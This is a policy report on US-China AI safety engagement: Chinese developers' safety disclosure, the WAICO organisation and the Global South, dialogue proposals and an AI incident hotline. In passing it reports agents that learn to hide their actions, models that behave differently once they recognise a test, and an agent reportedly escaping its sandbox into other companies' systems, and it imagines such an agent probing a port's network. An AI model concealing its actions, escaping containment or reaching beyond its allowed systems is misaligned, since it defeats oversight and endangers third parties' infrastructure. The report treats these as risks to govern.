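The American arrangements are also incomplete. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 executive order began to set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities, but the testing is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it.

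### What Chinese developers publish

A frontier safety framework is a company's public account of which AI abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. They include companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

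The most useful comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), because it applies the same 37 indicators to both countries. The institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a survey. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the results. On the scale below, an A is worth 4.0.

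| Company | Published safety framework | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | No | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
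| xAI (US) | Yes | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | 0.47 | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and is the domain that matters most for catastrophic risk. They do better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than both Meta and xAI. This is roughly what one would expect, since their regulator checks what chatbots tell the public.

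The index probably exaggerates the difference in what companies actually do. The institute admits it cannot easily tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey, and the index leaves out Moonshot, which makes Kimi. A published framework doesn't prove restraint, since the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

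Law explains part of the difference. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety policies, and China has no equivalent. The experts who graded the three Chinese companies thought the marks largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety, and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". Anyone trying to influence these companies may therefore do better to start with the people who write the rules. In May 2026 a TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI, which focuses on catastrophic risk, already belongs to that group, but a foreign organisation would probably find it much harder to join.

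Voluntary pledges have achieved less. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them as of 2025, and compliance was "patchy" worldwide. DeepSeek did not join a later round of Chinese pledges.

Chinese research on AI safety is stronger than Chinese companies' disclosure about it. Concordia AI has counted more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. Some deal directly with loss of control. A team at Fudan University built an automated way to test AI agents and found that weaker ones caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to hide what they were doing. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a plan for managing frontier risks, along with test results in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. The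 plan calls for suspending development or deployment of a model that crosses a "red line", and the lab reported that no model it tested had crossed one.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that compares 15 developers worldwide on hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia's report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Those trends cover the whole industry, so they can't be attributed to Chinese developers specifically.

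Some Chinese companies became more careful in the second half of 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot then limited Kimi's hacking ability, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. All of this happened after the index stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai's delay is the best evidence of greater care, because Z.ai competes by giving its models away and loses something by waiting.

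But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as a sign that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed down. Z.ai had been making its models better at security work, and said the models had found more than 2,400 software flaws. Both accounts can be true, because Z.ai improved the model's ability to find flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers, and then held back the version that attackers could have modified.

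### Growth first, or slow to start

Sceptics think Chinese leaders talk about safety mainly to impress foreigners. They can point out that the strongest language about catastrophe appears in speeches and voluntary guidance, while companies face penalties over labels. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that freer societies would consider parts of the official idea of safety unsafe. If a regulator rewards obedient answers, its testers may spend their time checking political content rather than dangers such as help with pathogens.

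Industry can also soften the rules. The draft on AI companions would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version only requires providers to give "necessary" help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The favourable view is that the Chinese state moves fast once its leaders decide something matters. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that the government drafted, significantly revised and brought into force its generative AI rules within months of ChatGPT's success. The rules took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The companion rules took about seven months from draft to enforcement. If Xi's warning in July marked such a decision, binding rules on dangerous abilities could arrive in 2027.

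Safety rules might also suit a government that puts growth first. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to step up testing of models' abilities before release. She argues in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that tighter rules and a willingness to slow releases make sense if Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use. A disaster caused by a Chinese model would hurt China's chances in that contest. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues more simply that a global catastrophe would also hurt Chinese people and their rulers, so Beijing should favour cheap measures that make one less likely.

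The record so far fits the sceptical view slightly better, because in the three years since the 2023 rules China has not required any company to test for catastrophic risks. But Chinese models have been near the frontier for only part of that time, and the most encouraging signs are all from the past six months.

### What would tell the two views apart

The text of the AI law would be much better evidence than more speeches, which we would expect on either view. *Emergency Response Measures* suggests that American leaders would take China more seriously if it passed binding rules at least as strong as SB 53. Ideally those rules would also cover models that companies use internally and weights they publish, which the 2023 rules handle poorly. A law that dealt only with content, labels and children would support the sceptics.

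The CAC could act sooner by adding tests for hacking and biological weapons to its existing security assessment. The tests would mean little if officials only warned the first company to fail and let it release its model anyway. Delaying a popular model from Alibaba or ByteDance until it passed would show that they were willing to give up some growth for safety.

Companies will provide evidence too. Z.ai delayed one model when its hacking abilities were in the news. If the company delayed a model over a less publicised danger, or published a test that its own model failed, that would suggest it had a policy and was not just reacting to attention.

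## Whether China and the Global South can be treated as separate choices

China aims much of its AI diplomacy at developing countries. For three years its officials have offered these countries training and technology and argued that they should help write the rules for AI. An American who goes to Beijing to talk only about frontier models may therefore have to discuss the Global South too, and an adviser in Addis Ababa may find that a Chinese ministry or company is already working there. If engagement with China and engagement with the Global South overlap enough, ranking one above the other makes little sense.

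### From principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, traces China's later programme to two of the initiative's principles. The first is respect for national sovereignty in how countries deploy AI. The second is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the United Nations so that poorer countries can catch up.

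The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, counts more than 140 co-sponsors. China and Zambia also co-chair a "Group of Friends" of 80 countries and UN bodies on the subject, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In September 2024 China and 53 African countries adopted a declaration that promised to make international rules for AI through the UN.

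In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing, data standards and sustainable development, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

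Ministers and officials from 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day Xi opened the city's annual AI conference with a speech on openness, human control of AI, learning between civilisations and a strong role for the UN. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI, run with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

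### What WAICO can do

WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November 2026. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua said that day that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had approved it three days earlier. The spokesman still spoke of getting the organisation running, with a focus on capacity-building for the Global South.

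Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It has four purposes: to develop AI for everyone's benefit, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access and address risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, building an open-source ecosystem, and aligning its members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting a model or telling a company what to do.

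A council of all WAICO's members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, that means at least 26, of whom 18 could pass a measure without the support of the other 20 members. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin with three members and hold meetings with two. Magliveras warns that it would then look more like a bilateral arrangement than an international organisation.

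Members pay annual contributions on a scale that is borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and may also reflect their ability to pay. Companies and individuals can contribute too if the council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. China will probably pay the largest share, and a company such as Alibaba could offer to help.

Membership is a better measure of support for China than the UN vote, because members take on dues and obligations. By that measure China has much less support, with 38 countries signed up to WAICO compared with more than 140 that co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. In Africa, 53 countries adopted the 2024 declaration with China, but only 13 appear on SESEC's list of the 37 signatories in August 2026. Some of the others may be waiting to see how WAICO works. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from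 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records five late signatures in one day, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

### What China offers and what it wants

Chinese officials describe all this as opening up a technology that the United States wants to keep for its friends. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), written by two Russian scholars for China Daily's think tank, gives the fullest version of this argument. It contrasts China's offer of shared infrastructure and open-source models with the Genesis Mission, an American programme that combines data from national laboratories with private computing power for trusted researchers. It argues that the American approach reserves advanced AI for allies, while China's widens participation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave this account some support in Shanghai. As quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first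 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

The contrast is overstated, because China has since proposed AI export controls and the United States also promotes its chips and models to developing countries. WAICO's relationship with the UN is also open to dispute. The agreement commits WAICO to working towards convergence with the UN's process, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by Caixin, describes WAICO as a way to shape governance outside the UN system.

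China has delivered only modest support so far. Okolo lists workshops in Shanghai and Beijing that drew participants from more than 40 countries, and Basu mentions cooperation centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Farming projects in Kenya and Nigeria, and a joint research facility with Brazil, had only been announced when Okolo wrote in January 2026. The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. Eight trained officials could make a difference to a small ministry but would not give a country an AI industry.

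China has done more through its companies. *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024), an Atlantic Council memo based on a private workshop, reports that Huawei, ZTE and SenseTime have provided tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for cables, surveillance cameras and government software in developing countries. DeepSeek has also gained users in Africa through its low prices, without diplomatic help.

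In return, China gets customers, particularly for cloud companies such as Alibaba, which has been expanding in Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. Workshop participants worried that a company that owns a country's network and data centres could push the government to adopt the company's AI.

China also wants the votes of developing countries, which hold about two-thirds of the seats in the UN General Assembly. This majority helps explain why China prefers to make rules there. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

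Finally, China wants relief from American restrictions. In Shanghai, Xi opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, interprets this as an attack on US controls. It also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China calls for openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research. That motive is believable, but it doesn't make the offer worthless to Ethiopia, since most aid programmes also serve the donor.

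### Does capacity-building push out safety?

Several Western critics worry mainly about freedom. The Strategist expects China to export rules that ignore human and political rights. Basu points out that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it. These are serious objections to letting China write the rules, but they have little to do with whether AI causes a global catastrophe.

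Dohmen reports a more relevant charge from people at the July 2024 workshop. They said Beijing separates capacity-building from governance and tells developing countries that Western-style governance raises costs and holds them back. Discussion then shifts from standards to data centres. As further evidence, the memo cites China's refusal to sign the agreements at that year's AI summit in Seoul.

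WAICO's priorities fit the charge. SESEC lists them as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Addressing risk is one of the agreement's four purposes, but none of the priorities is devoted to it.

However, China did not create the preference for adoption over safety that it is appealing to. The New Delhi summit, which India hosted, also put adoption first. The American government has hardly argued for putting safety first, and at the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance treated safety concerns as an obstacle to winning the AI race. The Shanghai audience that heard about training places also heard Xi's warning about losing control of AI. The people at the workshop mostly used "governance" to mean privacy, transparency and accountability, so their complaint only partly concerns catastrophic risk.

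Capacity-building can also be safety work. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in the Fudan University study *The Differentiated Global South* that real inclusion means enabling countries to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get computing power. An official who can evaluate a model for bias has some of the skills needed to check whether someone has stripped out its safeguards. The course lists for Xi's 5,000 places would therefore be good evidence on the critics' charge. The critics are right if the courses teach only how to use Chinese products.

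### Four kinds of developing country

Cai and Guan sort developing countries by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. They measure ability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They judge aims from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and choices of partner. They treat ability as more basic, because a government without computers or regulators has few policies to choose from. By their count, Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States has more than 4,400.

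The table sets their four types beside the list of WAICO's signatories in August 2026. One more country had joined by November.

| Type | Main aim | Examples | Signed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for development | Most African Union members | 13 African countries |
| Rule-balancing | Adapt outside rules on safety and compliance | ASEAN | 7 of ASEAN's 11 members |
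| Sovereignty-shaping | Control their own technology and rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Brazil |
| External-embedding | Work through regional and UN bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Cuba and Dominica |

Three of the four countries named as sovereignty-shaping were missing in August. They are also among the developing countries with the most money, engineers or computing power, so they matter most to frontier AI. Nobody can engage India through Beijing. For India and the Gulf states, there is a real choice between China and the Global South.

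Countries that signed the WAICO agreement have not simply joined China's side. ASEAN's members discuss interoperable standards with Washington, China's governance initiative with Beijing and practical skills with Delhi. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) calls this "participation without adoption". Malaysia signed in July and quickly complied with the American chip rule in November. A government that wants both American chips and Chinese training has good reason to keep both relationships.

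Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages. They also recommend that contracts with foreign suppliers include clauses to prevent lock-in. This recommendation is notable because it comes from Shanghai, and such clauses would protect an African ministry from Huawei as much as from Microsoft.

Turbov finds more common ground than the study's four types might suggest. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union, and found that these bodies shared priorities such as accountability, data protection and preparing workers, but pursued them differently. For example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov concludes that governments can cooperate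 without adopting identical rules. That may work for consumer protection, but it is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, where one country with a weak rule could be enough to cause the harm.

### If Washington and Beijing agree first

Work done in Beijing could benefit the Global South, because China's network could help spread a US-China agreement. If the two governments settled on a common test for whether a model helps people make pathogens, Beijing could propose it at WAICO, whose functions include aligning technical standards. Dozens of governments would then get a standard that they could not easily have developed themselves.

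The United States could take part in some of this without joining, because WAICO's council can admit any state as an observer. In a July podcast, CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), experts from Tsinghua and Fudan universities discussed practical US-China cooperation under WAICO, and whether Americans see the organisation as a public good or a geopolitical tool. The Trump administration seems to see it as a geopolitical tool, since its AI plan, according to Basu, offers little on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Even if the United States took part, an understanding about keeping humans in charge of weapons would have to be reached elsewhere, because WAICO cannot deal with military AI.

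Developing countries might also reject what the two powers agreed. Okolo argues that rules which rich countries make among themselves and impose on everyone else will lack the legitimacy governments need to implement them, and will fit badly with local laws and regulators. The African Union has said that Africans should set their own policies for AI, and in 2024 it called for global arrangements to reflect the Global South's perspectives.

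China and Russia proposed a treaty against space weapons in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, and even governments that wanted binding rules did not. The Strategist uses this case to suggest that China's AI diplomacy may fail too. The same could happen to any text that two powers draft for the rest of the world.

How much a rejection would matter depends on the agreement. The incident channel and an exchange of testing methods need nobody else's consent. But a limit on open-weight models would deprive developing countries of cheap AI, and they could object. It would also be awkward for Beijing, which has just ratified an agreement that commits WAICO to encouraging open-source AI and has spent three years telling these governments that it opposes closed clubs. A Chinese negotiator might raise the developing countries' objections sincerely or use them as an excuse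 to refuse, and the American side would need an answer in either case.

### If the United States stays away

The United States has cut back its own work in developing countries. Okolo reports that the government closed USAID, its main aid agency, which had run programmes on responsible AI. She also reports that AI Connect, a State Department programme, had held no events since November 2024, and that a partnership on inclusive AI with large technology companies was no longer operating. The government had announced $15 million for AI capacity-building, and then another $33 million through that partnership. The European Union has allocated €500.5 million to research partnerships with Africa in AI and other fields.

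Okolo wants the United States to return for reasons of influence, trade and security. Most future users of AI will live in developing countries, whose standards may last for decades. If Americans are absent, those standards may reflect Chinese and Russian ideas about state control. She also thinks countries with strong AI sectors of their own make more reliable partners than those that depend on a rival's technology.

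Her proposals concern the kind of help as much as the amount. She contrasts two American deals. In one, the State Department offered the delivery company Zipline up to $150 million to carry medical supplies in Africa, on condition that African governments signed contracts worth $400 million, which she doubts indebted countries can afford. In the other, a US government agency invested $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African company building computing capacity with Nvidia's technology. She prefers the second because Africans own what it builds. She also wants American companies to export small open models that local researchers can adapt, and wants funding to train local auditors and regulators under commitments that outlast a single administration.

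Most of this argument is about American influence, so it doesn't show that capacity-building would prevent a catastrophe. The proposal on auditors and regulators comes closest, because countries where people download and modify powerful models need someone who can test them. If nobody else pays for the training, China's courses may be the only ones available. Matching all 1,000 of China's annual places at a generous $20,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which a large foundation could afford without help from Congress.

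For now, China is less likely to set the terms alone than some fear. European governments, UN agencies and foundations are also active, and Basu finds that developing countries have not accepted Beijing's vision wholesale. Most want several partners. But WAICO is new, and its first council will write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations. If it starts work with only a few members, China will in effect decide those rules, and countries that join later will find them hard to change.

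### How far the choices overlap

Engagement with China and engagement with the Global South overlap most on open-weight models and technical standards, where China's promises to developing countries restrict what it can agree with Washington. They overlap little on the work now on the US-China agenda. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed an incident channel two months after the Shanghai signing, and no public account of their talks mentions WAICO. Different Chinese officials also handle the two subjects. The foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement, while trade negotiators run the talks with the United States.

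The earlier worked ranking started from invented figures in which a team in either place removed 0.03% of the total risk. Suppose the China team's success also spread through WAICO and removed 0.1% of the Global South's 3% share of the risk. That would add 0.003% of the total, a tenth of what the team had already achieved. A team in the Global South would add just as much if its work made Beijing slightly more cautious and removed 0.01% of China's 30% share. Effects of that size would break a tie but would rarely reverse a ranking in which one place was already ahead.

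A funder can therefore still rank the two, but should plan them together. Someone hired to work on Chinese policy towards open models should know what Indonesia and Kenya want from those models, and a funder paying to train regulators in Nairobi should account for the training some of them will also receive from China. India needs a separate decision, because it is outside WAICO and no agreement with Beijing will bring it in.

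## What rivals could agree on, and how it could be checked

Putting China first makes sense only if talks with it can produce something useful. The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a line for AI incidents, but have settled little about what either should do. Several people published plans for the talks in 2026, and the four compared here all ask for much less than a treaty.

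### Four plans for the dialogue

Sheehan calls his plan "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information that helped both. He would begin the exchange with methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. If that proved too sensitive, officials could discuss testing in more general terms. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models without copying its censorship.

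*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) takes up Sheehan's idea and specifies what the talks should leave out. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce three risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that damage infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models, although the two sides could discuss how to make such models harder to misuse.

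Excluding open-weight releases is a serious drawback, because publishing weights is the Chinese decision that most affects what criminals can download. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that Beijing would see pressure on this issue as an attempt to hold back its industry, and that Washington itself encourages open models. They are probably right on both points, but a better test for dangerous abilities would fit within their agenda, and a Chinese company that used one might choose to delay a release, as Z.ai did in August.

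Kimmel proposes a working group, based on the kinds of talks that have survived past quarrels. It would take on one or two subjects and begin with easy exchanges of information. In Kimmel's small poll of experts, the subjects that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were weapons misuse, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Kimmel also suggests that the governments ask companies and scientists for public comments before the talks, as Washington did for its new trade board with China.

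Xiao divides the agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and wider social risks. To limit misuse, the two countries could list types of infrastructure that deserve protection and AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. A joint technical group would work on malfunctions. She expects goodwill to be easiest to show on social risks, such as harm to children. For emergencies, she would first have the relevant agencies in each country name contact points.

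| Plan | Aim | Who takes part | Left out | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Safer systems in both countries, and knowledge of each other's safeguards | Governments, with unofficial experts on less sensitive subjects | Trading safety measures for chips | Compare tests for dangerous abilities |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | A common understanding of a few technical risks | Agency specialists and senior officials | Chip controls, access to American models, limits on open models | Regular exchanges on testing and mitigation |
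| Kimmel | Information sharing that can grow into cooperation | Governments, advised by companies and scientists | Export controls, censorship | A working group on one or two subjects |
| Xiao | Manage shared risks and avoid accidental crises | Governments, companies and scientists | No subject by name | Emergency contact points |

The three American plans keep chips out of the talks. Xiao does not ask for chips, but she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The presidents still talked, but the exchange between officials due that month apparently did not happen, though no public information links this to the new rules.

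Others would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who would seek agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. But James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told an audience at the Brookings Institution in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need.

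The four modest plans avoid that problem because they contain no promises that need verifying. For the same reason, they can't stop two governments from racing if both prefer to. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

### Which safety knowledge can be shared

Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it added far more safety than capability. Suppose a model's danger rises in proportion to its capability. His example, a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, would leave the rival's model with 0.75 × 1.02, or about 77%, of its original danger. A technique that made the model 5% safer and 10% more capable would leave it with 0.95 × 1.10, or about 105%, so sharing it would increase the danger.

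Nobody can measure either percentage that precisely, and a company that thinks its model has become safer may release it more widely. The rule is more useful for sorting kinds of knowledge than for calculating.

Containment is a topic rivals could readily discuss. Developers test risky models in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside it. At the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested discussing how to build sandboxes that models can't escape, and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. A stronger sandbox doesn't make the model inside it more capable, and Americans would benefit if a Chinese laboratory's agents stayed inside their sandbox.

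Tests of AI models' hacking ability are much harder to share, because realistic ones contain working attacks. Even the scores that count as dangerous can be secret. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds used in classified American tests could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. An American official could tell a Chinese counterpart that a test exists, but not what score would cause concern.

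Some tools are safe to share only in part. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have built classifiers, programs that flag dangerous nuclear questions put to a model, and other developers are getting the methodology through an industry body. A general description of how to build such a classifier might help a Chinese company too. Sharing the training examples would be riskier, because a bomb-maker could learn what to ask from a list of the most dangerous questions.

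Alignment is the doubtful case. MacCarthy and Schonander include it in their exchange and describe it partly as getting models to do what their users intend, but a model that does this is also a better product. Training on human feedback made chatbots both less harmful and far more useful, and a better way of keeping agents on task would probably do the same. Officials would have to judge alignment methods one by one, and many would fail Sheehan's test.

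CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* lists model weights, source code, classified data and sensitive military workflows as things the two governments need not share. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing" about incidents, including discussions based on public reports. For example, each government could say how it would have classified the OpenAI model's entry into an Australian health-statistics service. That would show whether they mean the same thing by a serious incident, without revealing any secrets.

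### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. The agent escapes its sandbox at 2 a.m. in Washington, which is mid-afternoon in China. It begins probing the network that schedules cranes at a Chinese port, and the cranes stop.

Something similar has reportedly happened between companies. According to Xiao, an OpenAI agent escaped during testing and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain it.

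The port's engineers would notice first. They would see traffic from an American cloud provider, just as they might if American military hackers had rented servers to hide behind. The company might notice only when someone read the logs the next morning, and it would then have to decide whether to tell the government. CAISI, the government's testing centre, is the obvious place to call, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary. For several hours, officials in Beijing could know that a port was under attack while nobody in Washington did.

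In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh describe one way to organise the call. The State Department would contact China's Foreign Ministry, with support from specialists at CAISI and the CAC, China's internet regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels tend to disrupt military channels first. Under the present arrangements, the call might instead go from the Treasury to China's trade negotiators, since those officials run the talks.

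The first message could be short, saying only when the agent got out, which addresses it was using, what kinds of systems it was looking for, whether the company had shut it down and whether copies might still be running. China could send back the port's logs, which would help the company find other victims. Karson and Koh would limit the line to technical facts, keep out intelligence and arguments over blame, and handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

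The company would withhold the model's weights and the methods that made it good at finding flaws. The hardest decision is whether to disclose the flaw itself. The port needs to know about it to make repairs, but if American hospitals run the same software, telling Beijing would give Chinese hackers a way in until the hospitals had fixed it. Washington could describe a temporary defence without revealing the flaw, or tell the software's maker first and Beijing a few hours later. The two governments would do better to choose a rule before an incident.

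American officials would also have to decide how sure to be before calling. If staying silent about a real incident does 20 times as much harm as sending a needless warning, they should call whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1 in 21 (about 4.8%). Of the calls made near that threshold, about 20 in every 21 would be false alarms.

So many false alarms could do damage. Chinese officials might disconnect their ports after the first call, suspect by the fifth that Washington was studying how they respond, and ignore the tenth. Karson and Koh want the two sides to use the line regularly for non-emergency messages, which would help each learn what a routine, uncertain warning from the other looks like.

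Silence can also be dangerous, and a working channel can make it more so. For example, Beijing might initially see a 10% chance that the port failure is a deliberate attack, and Washington might send a warning in 80% of accidents and, as a disguise, in 10% of attacks. A warning would then cut Beijing's estimate to about 1%, but silence would raise it to 33%. Without any channel, Beijing would learn nothing from silence, and its estimate would stay at 10%.

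The silence might only mean that a company hadn't reported its accident. Karson and Koh call incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the line anyway because waiting for reporting to mature may take too long. If companies reported accidents faster, fewer would go unexplained, but any remaining silence would look more suspicious.

The line would help less if the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model. Moonshot cannot see what people do with copies of Kimi K3 on their own machines. If one of those copies shut down a network in Ohio, officials in Beijing would probably have nothing to report, and Americans might think they were hiding something.

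### What happened to earlier hotlines

The best-known precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow, which came out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 and opened the following year. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces it to an American working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The two governments used the link dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

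The United States and China have had a presidential line since 1998 and a defence line since 2008, with worse results. Karson and Koh report that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line failed during the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on it need 48 hours' notice, so in the port example the cranes could stand idle for two days before anyone spoke.

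Crisis Group judges the US-China arrangements more favourably. It credits the two hotlines, a 1998 maritime safety agreement, rules of behaviour from 2014 and regular defence talks with contributing to stability, as the two countries have had no major incident since their aircraft collided in 2001. That is weak evidence for the oldest arrangements, because the maritime agreement and the presidential hotline already existed at the time of the collision.

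Chinese officials may see less value in hotlines than Americans do. An article in China-US Focus argues that Washington focuses on managing crises after they start, while China wants the United States not to provoke them. Someone who thinks this way may feel that answering hotline calls makes it less risky for the United States to provoke a crisis.

A runaway agent is a better subject for a hotline in this respect, because nobody meant to provoke anyone. Beijing also has its own reasons to want warnings. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials came to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking models, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. China's 2025 emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

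In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would build on the maritime talks rather than the hotlines. The two sides would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could make false alarms less harmful, since American officials could later explain why they had raised one. Regular meetings would also let officials on each side get to know each other before an emergency, though they would not guarantee that anyone answered during a crisis over Taiwan.

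### Who would answer

Asia Society points out that even if both presidents wanted cooperation, the people in each country who best understand frontier models would still have little authority, and those in charge would still lack the skills to evaluate the models. No agency on either side combines technical testing, power over national security and a mandate to negotiate.

In Washington, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot order a company to do anything. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations, although by July it was assessing Kimi K3 with British testers. The National Security Agency has far more influence and strong technical skills, but a spy agency is an awkward partner for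 a first conversation with China. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has a small staff and has traditionally played little part in AI policy.

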